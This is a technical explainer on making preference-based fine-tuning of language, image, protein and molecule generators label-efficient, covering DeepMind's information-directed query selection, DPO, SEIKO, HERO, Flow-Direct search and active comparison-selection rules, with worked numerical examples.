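Tanking could be overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true preference falls, or numerical instability. Plotting the learned reward next to the win rate would help to tell them apart. *Nemotron-Cascade* also describes preference training that collapses early, so the problem isn't confined to DeepMind's code. Its remedies are adding a KL penalty toward a frozen reference model and choosing a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

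### Choosing pairs with an epistemic neural network

The information-directed algorithm adds an epistemic neural network to the reward model. Besides the prompt and answer, this network takes an index Z from 0 to 100 and gives a somewhat different reward for each value. The large Gemma network computes one list of features, and small networks called heads turn the features into scores. At Z = 0, the score comes from the main head, which is the one that trains the generator. Each of the other 100 values adds together the outputs of two heads:

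- a prior network, which starts with random weights and never changes
- a trained network, which learns from the comparisons so that the sum of the two outputs predicts the rater's choices.

All these heads together increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

The fixed random networks make the ensemble's members disagree where resampling could not, as in the illustrator's early comparisons, where every loose picture showed an animal and every glossy one a building. Suppose we can tell from her clicks only that the weights on looseness and animals add up to 2. One prior network starts with weights of 1.5 and −0.5, and training adds 0.5 to each, giving 2 and 0. Another starts with −1 and 1, and training adds 1 to each, giving 0 and 2. Both members fit her past choices equally well, but for a loose house against a glossy animal, one predicts an 88% chance that she picks the house and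 the other predicts 12%. The resampled linear models all predicted 50%.

To choose a query, the generator writes 16 answers to the prompt, which form 120 pairs. For each pair, the program computes the variance of the 100 predicted choice probabilities, then sends the pair with the largest variance to the rater. With the two members above, the variance is about 0.14 for the house and the glossy animal. It is zero for another loose animal against a glossy building, because both members predict 88%. It is also zero when every member predicts 50%, so the rule avoids pairs that all members already predict to be close. An earlier paper by the same team, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), used such a network to choose comparisons but left the language model unchanged.

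One of the training prompts asks whether a remark about the water in vegetables is positive or negative. The pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the largest was "positive" and "Neutral." Asghari and colleagues selected these pairs before the heads had learned from any labels, so the variance could only reflect how differently the Gemma network represents the two answers. At first, the rule therefore selects pairs of dissimilar answers, and it becomes sensitive to gaps in the evidence later.

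The ensemble doesn't capture uncertainty in the shared Gemma network. Training the main head adjusts that network, but the 100 trained heads learn with it frozen. Like the last-layer Laplace approximation, the ensemble therefore misses the uncertainty that arises when the network represents two qualities with one feature. The researchers leave uncertainty in the deeper layers to future work.

### How much of the saving comes from query choice

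The information-directed algorithm matched offline training with fewer than 20,000 of the 200,000 labels, or under about 310 batches. Periodic training uses periods of 400 batches, so at that point the rater would still have been seeing answers from the starting generator.

The complete algorithm achieves the tenfold saving in labels. In the plotted curves, periodic and plain online training both beat offline training, but neither matches the information-directed version. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, an independent newsletter review, also notes this. The researchers publish the win rates only as curves and don't report how many labels each change saves separately.

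The gap between the plain online and information-directed curves isolates the effect of query choice fairly well, because both algorithms update the generator in the same way. The information-directed algorithm has a larger main head, but the researchers found that this head did not improve the other algorithms. Its 100 uncertainty heads affect the generator only through the pairs they select. However, the generator also trains directly on those pairs, and it may learn more from two clearly different answers than from two similar ones, even if the label adds nothing to the reward model.

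The gap between offline and online training is harder to interpret because online training changes four things at once. It draws answers from an improving generator, adds the nudge, uses four times as many training pairs per label, and chooses pairs from the extremes of 16 answers. An offline run with the last three changes would show how much of the gain comes from fresh answers. Without that run, the experiment supports only the online recipe as a whole.

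Neither label count includes the comparisons used for tuning. The offline algorithm saves a copy of the generator every 160 updates and keeps the one with the best win rate on the 1,000 tuning prompts. Over 3,125 batches, that takes about 20 evaluations, or 20,000 judgements by the simulated rater, which equals the information-directed algorithm's whole budget. The team also developed all four algorithms by trial and error. Simulated judgements cost little, but a developer using human raters would have to pay for the extra judgements or do without them.

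### The projected thousandfold gain

To project the gain, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rates of the offline and information-directed algorithms:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number of labels at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and b controls how fast the remaining losses shrink. If b were 0.1, doubling the labels would remove about 7% of the remaining losses. The team fitted a and b separately for each algorithm but did not report the values.

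Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels that would match n information-directed ones. That number grows as n^(b₁/b₀), where b₁ comes from the information-directed curve and b₀ from the offline one. If 20,000 information-directed labels match 200,000 offline ones and a million match a billion, then a 50-fold increase in information-directed labels corresponds to a 5,000-fold increase in offline labels, so b₁/b₀ must be about 2.2.

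There were 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison for each. The projection therefore extends the offline curve 5,000-fold beyond its last measurement, and the information-directed curve at least fivefold. Over that distance, small errors in the fit can change the projected gain substantially. If the information-directed curve at 20,000 labels still matched the offline curve at 200,000, the gain at a million labels would be about 460-fold with b₀ 10% larger and about 2,600-fold with b₀ 10% smaller.

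The shape of the curve is also an assumption. It approaches a win rate of 100%, but a trained generator can at best tie on prompts where the starting generator already gives the best possible answer. If one prompt in ten is like this, the win rate can't rise above 95%. The curve could also understate the gain. If offline training levelled off below the information-directed algorithm, no number of offline labels would match it and the gain would be infinite. Unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured, the thousandfold saving depends on a formula that nobody has tested at that scale.

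### The simulated rater

The tenfold saving also applies to a simulated rater. The researchers argue that a rater built on Gemini 1.5 Pro makes choices more complex than a nine-billion-parameter model can represent, so success with it should carry over to people. This reasonably answers the objection that the reward model could simply copy the rater. But however complex its scores are, the simulated rater turns them into choices with the same Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes, so its mistakes have exactly the distribution that the training loss is based on. It also doesn't tire, change its standards during a sitting or favour the answer on the left, and its preferences are never cyclic.

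Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), three of whom also worked on the 2026 experiments, give a reason to take this seriously in *RLHF and IIA*. Bradley–Terry and similar models assume that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available, a property known as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Suppose the illustrator is equally likely to choose a loose picture or a glossy one, and someone adds a near-copy of the loose one. She would probably still pick the glossy picture half the time, but the assumption implies she would pick it a third of the time. Xu and colleagues argue that algorithms built on this assumption can reward answers people do not prefer, especially when developers introduce new kinds of query or new learning algorithms. Experiments with a simulated rater that satisfies the assumption cannot detect this failure.

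The same rater supplies the training labels and the judgments behind the final win rate. If the generator learns to exploit a quirk in the rater's scores, that will count as an improvement in the evaluation. A panel of people, or even a second reward model trained on different data, would be a stronger test.

Other laboratories can't easily run that test. The researchers write that they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results. The prompts are internal, and the paper gives no values for ε, β or η. The researchers also measured the saving at a far larger scale than the illustrator's 600 clicks, which would fill nine batches. At a minute each, 20,000 comparisons would take more than 330 hours.

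### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the generator on the comparisons themselves. Rearranging the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives the reward:

r(x) = β log[p(x)/p₀(x)] + β log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which becomes

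P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β log[p(A)/p₀(A)] + β log[p(B)/p₀(B)])]

Training adjusts the generator to make the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. It needs only the probabilities that the generator and the reference model give to each answer, so nobody has to compute Z.

The generator's implicit reward is β log[p(x)/p₀(x)]. In the two-picture example from the start, training with β = 0.5 raised the loose picture's probability from 10% to 45% and lowered the glossy one's from 90% to 55%. The implicit rewards are 0.5 × log 4.5 = 0.75 and 0.5 × log 0.61 = −0.25. They differ by 1, the true gap. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) defines a generator's induced reward as the reward for which that generator is already optimal. DPO therefore still fits a reward model, but the reward model and the generator share one set of weights.

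Online DPO applies this loss to fresh pairs from the current generator. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the generator without a separate reward model, and their best attempt did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their online algorithm. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that a separate reward model can score any number of unlabelled answers. This let them train on 512 pairs from 64 labels, while plain online DPO would get only 64 pairs. A separate model may also judge new answers better. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that a separately trained preference model classified comparisons between generated answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, and that its predicted probabilities were closer to the true ones.

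Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, make the best recent case for online DPO. They compared it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a prompt and learns from how far each score is above or below the group average. They used both methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on users' requests to a chatbot. The length-corrected win rates below come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model, here GPT-4, judges the answers.

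| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% |
| DPO with new answers from an updated generator every 10 steps | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 75.2% |

The lead over GRPO varies with the judge and the task. With GPT-4o as the judge, it shrinks to 62.8% against 59.1%, and on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, GRPO leads by 54.3 to 50.4 with the same judge. The two methods were about equal on maths problems with checkable answers. But the gap between offline and online DPO is large in every comparison on users' requests, and updating the answer-writing generator only every ten steps reduced performance only slightly. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw online DPO training suddenly diverge, and reduced the problem by changing an optimiser setting.

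These experiments do not contradict DeepMind's finding, because they don't test how well training works with a limited number of labels. For users' requests, the labels came from Athene-RM-8B, an already trained reward model that scored as many answers as the training needed. *WildReward* (2026) also uses a reward model, trained on real conversations with users, to score eight new answers to each prompt, and then trains on the best and the worst with DPO. In both cases DPO replaces the reinforcement learning step, but a separate reward model still supplies the labels. The illustrator has no trained model of her taste, so she would have to train one from her clicks or train on the clicks directly with DPO. Comparing those two options fairly would require giving both the same few hundred or few thousand human choices and tuning both with equal care.

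## Running the loop on an image, protein or molecule generator

The illustrator's image generator goes through the same four steps as a language model, and so do generators that design proteins and molecules. They differ from language models in how easily an output can be worthless, how they produce outputs, and often how much a label costs.

Fine-tuning an image, protein or molecule generator has to explore without leaving the tiny region of valid outputs, where the reference model already concentrates. Almost every grid of pixels is static, and almost every graph of atoms breaks the rules of chemistry. A green fluorescent protein is a chain of 237 amino acids, each of one of 20 kinds, so there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible chains, and almost none would fold into a working protein. A laboratory that tests a protein that doesn't fold uses up a label and learns nothing about which proteins glow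 brightest. Trained language models have this problem less often, because they seldom write something that a person cannot judge.

A diffusion model also produces its output through many small continuous denoising steps, often about 50 for a picture. A slight shift in one step slightly changes the finished picture. If the reward model is a neural network, the program can therefore work backwards through all the steps to calculate how each of the generator's weights affects the score. This is called direct backpropagation. It is harder to apply to text, because a token is either chosen or not. The drawback of having many steps is that a half-made picture is mostly noise, so nobody can say how good it is.

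Finally, a label may require a laboratory experiment that takes days. When it does, projects normally have a few hundred or a few thousand labels, whereas the DeepMind experiment used 200,000.

### SEIKO step by step

*Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* introduced SEIKO, an algorithm for these conditions, in 2024. The generator starts as the reference model p₀. Each round i has five steps.

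1. Sample: draw a batch of outputs from the current generator, pᵢ₋₁.
2. Label: get a noisy numerical score, r(x) + noise, for each output, and add it to the scores from earlier rounds.
3. Refit the reward model r̂ᵢ to all the scores so far. Since the labels are numbers, this is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large weights, and the Bradley–Terry model isn't needed.
4. Refit an uncertainty estimate gᵢ(x), which should be at least as large as the reward model's error on x.
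5. Update: without asking for new labels, train the generator to maximise

average of [r̂ᵢ(x) + gᵢ(x)] − β × KL(p‖p₀) − γ × KL(p‖pᵢ₋₁)

The term gᵢ(x) is an exploration bonus. It raises the score of outputs that the reward model knows little about, so that the generator produces some of them and the next round of labels covers them. The weight β is the price of moving away from the reference model, as before, and γ is the price of moving away from the previous round's generator. (The paper writes these two weights as α and β.)

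The researchers tested two kinds of bonus. One is an upper confidence bound, or UCB, for a reward that is a weighted sum of features φ(x):

g(x) = C × min(1, √(φ(x)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹φ(x)))

Here Σ adds up φφᵀ over the labelled outputs, I is the identity matrix, and C and λ are constants. Suppose λ = 1 and the illustrator has scored 99 pictures with the same feature vector, of length 1. For another picture with that vector, the square root is √(1/100), or 0.1. For a picture whose feature vector has length 1 but is perpendicular to theirs, the square root is 1, so the bonus is ten times as large.

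The other version uses a bootstrap ensemble, with three members for proteins and molecules and four for images, and scores each output by the ensemble's highest prediction. This favors outputs on which the members disagree.

The program can compute both penalties without knowing the probability of a finished picture. At each denoising step, the old and new generators draw from normal distributions with the same spread but different centres. The divergence between these distributions is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance, and the program adds this up along the path. The total could exceed the divergence between the finished pictures, since two generators might reach the same pictures by different paths. At the optimum, the two divergences are equal because the reward depends only on the finished picture, so the best generator changes how often each picture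 appears but not the distribution of paths to it.

On Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, the researchers saved memory by training a small set of added weights instead of the full network. They also ran the backward calculation through a random number of the 50 steps rather than all of them.

### Why the generator stays among valid outputs

The objective in step 5 has an exact solution, as the objective with one penalty did:

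pᵢ(x) = exp[(r̂ᵢ(x) + gᵢ(x)) / (β + γ)] × pᵢ₋₁(x)^(γ/(β+γ)) × p₀(x)^(β/(β+γ)) / Z

When γ is 0, the solution reduces to the formula with one penalty. Otherwise, it is a weighted geometric mean of the previous generator and the reference model, multiplied by the exponential of the optimistic reward.

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. If the reference model gives a molecule a probability of zero, the last factor in the formula is zero, and so is the molecule's new probability, however large the reward or the bonus. The same argument applies in every round. The bonus can therefore steer the generator only to unfamiliar outputs within the reference model's support. The researchers stress that this holds only if β is above zero.

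The guarantee applies to the exact solution, which a trained network only approximates. Zero probability is also an idealisation, because a diffusion model whose last step adds Gaussian noise gives every grid of pixels some minute probability. In practice, then, the penalty strongly discourages static but doesn't forbid it. The same limit can also exclude images the illustrator wants. If the generator cannot draw a loose ink line at all, no number of rounds will teach it to from scores alone.

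### The regret theorem

Regret compares the generators from the K rounds with the best one the algorithm could have used. The value of a generator, J(p), is the usual objective with a penalty toward the reference model, computed with the true reward r. The theorem requires γ to be 0 in the first round and to grow by β in each later one. Then, for any competing generator π,

J(π) − average of J(pᵢ) over the K rounds ≤ 2 × average of gᵢ(x) over the rounds and their outputs

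with high probability, provided that the bonus really does exceed the reward model's error on every valid output. The loop can thus lose value only while it is producing outputs about which it is still uncertain.

The proof relies on gᵢ being at least as large as the error, which puts the optimistic reward r̂ᵢ + gᵢ between the true reward and the true reward plus 2gᵢ. So the competitor's true reward is at most its optimistic reward, and the optimistic reward of the algorithm's own generator exceeds its true reward by at most 2gᵢ on average, which gives the right-hand side.

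It remains to show that the competitor can't win on the optimistic rewards. Since pᵢ maximises round i's objective, the competitor's lead in that round is at most

γ × KL(π‖pᵢ₋₁) − (γ + β) × KL(π‖pᵢ)

The next round's γ equals this round's γ + β, so each round's second term cancels the next round's first term. Summing over all the rounds leaves only the very first term, which is zero because γ starts at 0, and the very last term, which can't be positive.

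This schedule also simplifies the generator's formula to pᵢ ∝ p₀ × exp(r̄/β), where r̄ is the plain average of the optimistic rewards from rounds 1 to i. A mistake in the first round's reward therefore still has a weight of 1/i in round i.

If the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the bound shrinks on the order of d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each label reduces the bonus in the direction of that output's features, and there are only d independent directions. The squares of the bonuses, before multiplication by C, therefore add up to about d log K, so the average bonus is at most about √(d log K / K). Multiplying this average by C, which has to grow roughly as √d to cover the reward model's error, gives d/√K.

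Halving the bound, d/√K, takes four times as many rounds (K), and doubling the number of features (d) also quadruples the rounds needed. In the theorem, each round has one sample and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the loss per round can't exceed 1. With 200 features and 2,000 samples, d/√K is 4.5, so the bound guarantees nothing at the size of a real experiment. It does show that the loss per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

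### The experiments

The labels in the experiments came from trained models, with noise added, rather than from people or laboratories. For proteins, the true reward was a network that the researchers had trained on measured fluorescence. For images, it was the LAION Aesthetics Predictor, which others had trained on more than 400,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. For molecules, it was a network that predicts a standard index of drug-likeness.

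The protein run had four rounds of 500 labels, and the molecule run had four rounds of 2,500. The image run doubled its batch each round, from 1,024 to 8,192, for a total of 15,360. It used prompts for 50 animals in training and six others, including a cheetah and an octopus, in testing.

The table gives each method's average value. This value includes a penalty with a weight of only 0.00001, so the figures are close to plain average rewards.

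| Method | Protein fluorescence, 2,000 labels | Image aesthetics, 15,360 labels | Drug-likeness, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive | 3.66 | 7.22 | 0.82 |
| Guidance | 3.62 | 5.78 | 0.73 |
| Online PPO | 3.63 | 6.13 | 0.76 |
| Greedy loop | 3.62 | 6.24 | 0.72 |
| SEIKO with UCB bonus | 3.84 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| SEIKO with bootstrap bonus | 3.87 | 7.77 | 0.88 |

The non-adaptive method collects all its labels on outputs of the reference model, fits one reward model and fine-tunes against it. Guidance collects the same labels but uses the reward model to steer each denoising step, without changing the generator's weights. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, updates the generator directly on the scores. It fits no reward model, so it can't score new outputs between labels.

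Both versions of SEIKO beat every baseline on all three tasks. Surprisingly, the greedy loop, which also learns in rounds, did worse than the non-adaptive baseline. It scored only slightly lower on proteins (3.62 against 3.66), but almost a full point lower on the aesthetic scale for images. Its molecules were also the least varied. Collecting labels in rounds is therefore not enough to save labels, and can waste them.

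*Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* defines the greedy baseline as the same algorithm with the exploration bonus set to zero and the previous-round penalty removed, so the missing bonus may not explain the difference on its own. The paper also adds in brackets that there is "no KL term". Read literally, the definition keeps the penalty toward the reference model. If "no KL term" rules out that penalty too, the greedy loop has no penalty at all, and nothing stops it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes far from the reference model.

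The appendix doesn't resolve this, because it lists one KL setting per task for SEIKO and none for the greedy loop. On images, it also uses the same symbol for PPO's penalty, which is measured from the reference model. So the experiments can't show how much of the gain comes from the bonus and how much from either penalty. Two more runs would have separated them, one removing only the bonus and one removing only the previous-round penalty.

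The settings give some reason to doubt that the bonus explains most of the gap between the UCB version and the greedy loop. The appendix lists C as 0.01 for images and 0.002 for proteins. Under the printed formula, the bonus can then add at most 0.01 to an aesthetic score, while the gap is 1.93. Unless the code scales the bonus differently, most of the gap must come from a penalty or from tuning. The bootstrap bonus has no such cap and may matter more.

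A bonus this small also falls outside the theorem, which applies only when the bonus exceeds the reward model's error. Each task has a single KL setting, which suggests that γ stayed constant instead of growing as the theorem requires. The experiments therefore test a somewhat different algorithm from the one the theorem covers.

The label counts don't convert directly into comparison counts either. If true scores vary ten times as much as the noise, one score provides about 3.3 bits of information, whereas a comparison provides at most 1.

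### HERO and human labels

*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected its labels from people and used far fewer of them. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on tasks such as drawing "one blue rose in a vase", where the original model often gets the number, the colour or the vase wrong. In each round, a person marks every picture in a batch as good or bad and then picks the best of the good ones.

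These good/bad labels are too coarse to train on directly because they treat all good pictures as equal. The program therefore trains a small embedding network, which turns each picture's compressed representation into a list of numbers. For each pair of a good and a bad picture, the training loss is zero once the good picture's cosine similarity to the best picture exceeds the bad picture's by at least 0.5. The paper prints the two similarities in the opposite order, which would push good pictures away from the best one. A picture's reward is its similarity to the best picture. The program updates the generator with the method from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, which makes each denoising step more or less likely in proportion to the reward.

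The finer differences in this reward come from the embedding rather than from the person's judgments. If the illustrator's favourite is a loose drawing of a fox, a loose drawing of a house may score lower than a loose drawing of a dog, even though she marked both as good. The method avoids training a full reward model, but its reward can still depend on an irrelevant feature of the favourite, the same kind of early reward error as the preference for animals.

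The second idea is to reuse noise, since the random pattern a picture starts from influences the result. The program stores the starting noise of every good picture. In the next round, it draws half of its starting patterns from near the favourite's noise and half from near the noise of the good pictures.

Reusing noise helps most when good pictures are rare. If one picture in ten is good, a batch of 16 contains no good picture 19% of the time, and each good/bad label gives 0.47 bits of information. If reusing noise raises the share to a half, each label gives a full bit. But the loop draws no fresh starting noise after the first round, so the labeller's earliest choices narrow what she sees later. Hiranaka and colleagues found that drawing more from the favourite's noise speeds up training but can reduce variety or final accuracy.

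Their reported fourfold saving is for one task, correcting distorted body parts, and is measured against one baseline, D3PO. D3PO is a DPO-style method that trains on human labels and needs about 5,000 of them, so a fourfold saving would mean about 1,250. For the other tasks, which include counting, spatial reasoning, personal styles and reducing sexual or otherwise unsafe content, they used about 500 labels each. That would fit within the illustrator's 600 clicks, though each label is a judgment of one picture, not a comparison of two.

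### Searching with the weights fixed

SEIKO and HERO both change the generator's weights. Several newer methods keep the weights fixed and use the feedback to steer generation. Guidance also did this in the SEIKO experiments and performed poorly, but its reward model was fitted only once, to outputs of the reference model. The newer methods keep collecting labels during the search.

A search program has to choose which partly generated pictures to finish, but it can't score them directly. Programs commonly score the denoiser's estimate of the finished picture instead. But the same partial picture can lead to many different finished ones, and the estimate is close to their average, which may resemble none of them. A flow map is a network that turns a partial sample into a finished one in a single evaluation.

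*Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) shows the difference on a toy problem, where the generator draws points on a ring and the reward favours a zigzag shape. The search kept 10,000 partial samples and repeatedly copied the promising ones and discarded the rest. It recovered the zigzag in six rounds of copying when it used the flow map, but took more than 150 rounds and ended in shapeless blobs when it used the denoiser's estimate. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) extends this by adding a random input, so that one partial sample yields many different finished ones, each in one step. The average of their rewards estimates how promising the partial sample is.

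Ji, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrap Flow-Map Tree Sampling Enables Online Feedback Driven Search*, apply this to preferences that emerge only from feedback. Their method arranges partial samples in a tree and can complete a path from any depth with one network evaluation. It explores broadly at first, then gradually shifts to refining the best regions found. They argue that earlier search methods work well only within a narrow part of the generator's distribution, which is a serious weakness when the first labels may point to the wrong part. They report large improvements over their baselines. The one-step paths save computing time, but that does not necessarily mean the method needs fewer labels.

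### How Flow-Direct reuses every score

Tan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Direct*, focus on labels. They observe that most search methods use a score for one local decision and then discard it, whereas theirs keeps every scored sample. It works with flow models, close relatives of diffusion models, which move a sample from noise at time 0 to a finished picture at time 1 along a velocity that the network computes. Flow-Direct adds a correction to that velocity at each step:

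correction = (average weighted by closeness and reward − average weighted by closeness alone) / (1 − t)

Both averages are over the finished samples that already have scores. Closeness is how well a scored sample fits the current half-made one at time t, and a reward of r multiplies a sample's weight by exp(r). Suppose two scored pictures fit equally well, and the loose one has a reward of 1 and the glossy one 0. Their weights are 73% and 27% with rewards, and 50% each without. The correction points from the glossy picture toward the loose one, with strength 0.23/(1 − t).

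In theory, each round multiplies the probability of an output by exp(r), so after n rounds the distribution is p₀(x) × exp(n × r(x)) / Z, which is the KL-penalised solution with β = 1/n. Two rounds would therefore raise the share of loose pictures from 10% to 45%, just as fine-tuning does with β = 0.5. Search and fine-tuning can target the same distribution. Flow-Direct targets it without fitting a reward model, but has no exploration bonus and no penalty that stops the distribution from sharpening, so the developer has to choose when to stop.

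Tan and colleagues gave each run 1,600 scores, in 100 rounds of 16. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flow-Direct reached an aesthetic score of 7.18, compared with 6.61 for DSearch, the best of four other search methods. It matched DSearch's final score with 5.8 times fewer evaluations, and this saving ranged from 2 to 100 times across all tasks and baselines. On three-dimensional car shapes, Flow-Direct lowered the predicted drag coefficient to 0.16, while the next best method reached 0.18. Computer programs supplied all the scores. A person's clicks would first have to be converted into numbers. Because each score enters the exponent directly, a careless click would distort the correction near that sample until other scores outweighed it.

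### When search is preferable

The aesthetic scores of 7.18 for Flow-Direct and 8.17 for SEIKO are not comparable because the image models differ, and Flow-Direct used 1,600 labels on a single prompt, while SEIKO used 15,360 across 50 prompts. Tan and colleagues compared their method only with other search methods, so their results don't show whether search or fine-tuning needs fewer labels for the same quality.

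The choice therefore depends mostly on how many outputs the developer needs. A Flow-Direct run generates 1,600 complete pictures of 50 steps each, or 80,000 steps, for one prompt. That is reasonable for someone who wants one car body or a handful of candidate molecules, because the labels cost far more than the computing and the goal is only to find the best sample. A fine-tuned generator takes more work to set up, since someone has to train it, but it then generates each picture in the usual 50 steps.

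Search can reduce the number of new labels it needs by reusing scores. Tan and colleagues applied scores collected for pictures of dogs to a prompt for a cat, and the style carried over with no new labels, though they show this only with sample images. The correction also takes time and memory in proportion to the number of stored samples.

Search also makes mistaken feedback easier to undo, though no easier to notice. If the illustrator realises after 200 clicks that she has been rewarding animals, she can delete those scores and start again, because search leaves the generator unchanged. With fine-tuning, she would need a saved copy of the old weights.

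Some methods don't work with every generator. Flow-Direct needs access to the sampling steps, which a commercial service may not offer, and it doesn't work on discrete diffusion models, which many researchers use for DNA and protein sequences. The illustrator would do better to fine-tune for a picture book with dozens of different scenes in one style. If she only needs a cover, she could search for one without changing the generator.

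## Choosing which outputs to compare

A generator can produce many more pairs than a person can judge. Twenty pictures of one scene form 190 pairs, and the illustrator will look at only a handful. The simplest selection rule shows her two random pictures from the current generator. Other rules use the reward model to look for pairs whose labels should be more useful. Some researchers report that these rules need half the labels or fewer, while others find that random pairs do just as well.

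### Six rules applied to four pictures

Suppose the generator has produced four images for one prompt. The reward model gives each image an estimated reward and a standard deviation, and we treat the errors in the estimated rewards as independent.

| Picture | Estimated reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The rules use three quantities for each pair of outputs. The uncertainty in the gap is the square root of the sum of the two outputs' variances. The spread is the standard deviation of the predicted choice probability, in percentage points. The optimistic gap is the estimated gap plus the two outputs' standard deviations.

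| Pair | Estimated gap | Uncertainty in the gap | Spread | Uncertainty minus gap | Optimistic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1.0 | 1.02 | 18.6 | 0.02 | 2.2 |
| A–C | 1.6 | 0.36 | 5.1 | −1.24 | 2.1 |
| A–D | 2.0 | 0.45 | 5.0 | −1.55 | 2.6 |
| B–C | 0.6 | 1.04 | 20.5 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| B–D | 1.0 | 1.08 | 19.4 | 0.08 | 2.4 |
| C–D | 0.4 | 0.50 | 11.4 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

Random on-policy sampling gives each pair a one-in-six chance of being chosen. It takes no extra computation and doesn't depend on the reward model being right.

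A near-tie rule picks the smallest estimated gap, C–D, because even comparisons carry the most Fisher information. But the rule ignores how well the model already knows the gap. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, correct this by picking the pair with the largest value of

confidence width − |estimated gap|

The confidence interval must shrink this far before it excludes zero and we can tell which picture is better. With a width of one standard deviation, the rule picks B–C.

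The greatest-disagreement rule picks the pair with the largest variance in predicted choice probability across an ensemble, as in the DeepMind experiment. A variant called InfoMax uses the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities instead. Both rules also pick B–C here.

Dueling Thompson sampling comes from research on dueling bandits, where the goal is to find the best option through paired comparisons while using few trials on bad ones. It draws a reward for each picture from the model's distribution and selects the picture with the highest reward, then draws again to select an opponent. A has the highest reward in 84% of the draws and B in the other 16%, so the method almost always shows A with B.

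Optimal experimental design asks which comparisons would determine the reward model's weights most precisely. If z = φ(A) − φ(B) is the difference in features and H is the information matrix of the comparisons so far, one version picks the pair with the largest

√(zᵀH⁻¹z)

This is the uncertainty in the gap, regardless of how large the gap is, so the rule picks B–D. A D-optimal design instead maximises the determinant of H, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights.

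Large-gap rules try to pick two outputs that clearly differ in quality. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) proposed two such rules. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest optimistic gap, which here is A–D. If we double the allowance for uncertainty, it picks B–D. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) pairs the highest-scoring picture in one random draw with the lowest-scoring picture in another, which usually gives A–D. Both rules follow the "delta learning hypothesis", which holds that a generator learns more from the difference between two answers than from how good either one is.

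### Evidence that selection saves labels

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2025) introduces ADPO, an algorithm that requests a human label for a pair only when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it trains on a label computed from its own prediction. ADPO matched ordinary DPO with about half the human labels.

Ji, He and Gu prove a bound for a related algorithm. If the reward depends on d features and Δ is the smallest gap between the best answer to a prompt and a worse one, the number of queries is at most of order d²/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds, because the algorithm makes no more queries once its uncertainty is low enough. With 10 features, a gap of 0.5 gives 400 queries and a gap of 0.1 gives 10,000, before constants. Language models often write answers of nearly equal quality,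 which makes Δ tiny and the bound very large. Ji, He and Gu acknowledge that the developer must either know Δ in advance or try several values. The bound therefore doesn't predict the measured halving.

Zhao and Jun give an example of how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose d comparisons each measure a separate weight, and all the weights are 1 except one, which is a small ε. A rule that always picks the comparison with the widest interval spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels to get every sign right. The width-minus-gap rule stops choosing comparisons for the easy weights and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

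They also prove an instance-dependent guarantee, meaning that the number of labels depends on the actual gaps and not on the worst case. It applies to a more elaborate algorithm, whose main cost is the smallest achievable value of

the largest, over all pairs, of (variance of the estimated gap) / (true gap)²

Apart from logarithmic factors, this number of comparisons is within a factor of 1.2 of a theoretical lower bound when no true gap exceeds 2, and within a factor of 19 when gaps reach 5. To obtain the guarantee, the algorithm repeats all its chosen comparisons at the end, because the confidence formula fails when comparisons are chosen in response to earlier answers.

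For their main experiment, Zhao and Jun used recorded human choices from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. They fitted only a linear last layer on features from a frozen Gemma model, adding 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs, models trained on pairs chosen by the width-minus-gap rule predicted held-out choices better than models trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while pure near-tie sampling started slowly and almost caught up. In a synthetic test where the near-ties all shared one direction, pure near-tie sampling used its labels on that direction and did far worse than every other method. When the fitted models picked the best of eight answers, the width-minus-gap rule again did best on average, though some confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun did not train a generator on any of these reward models.

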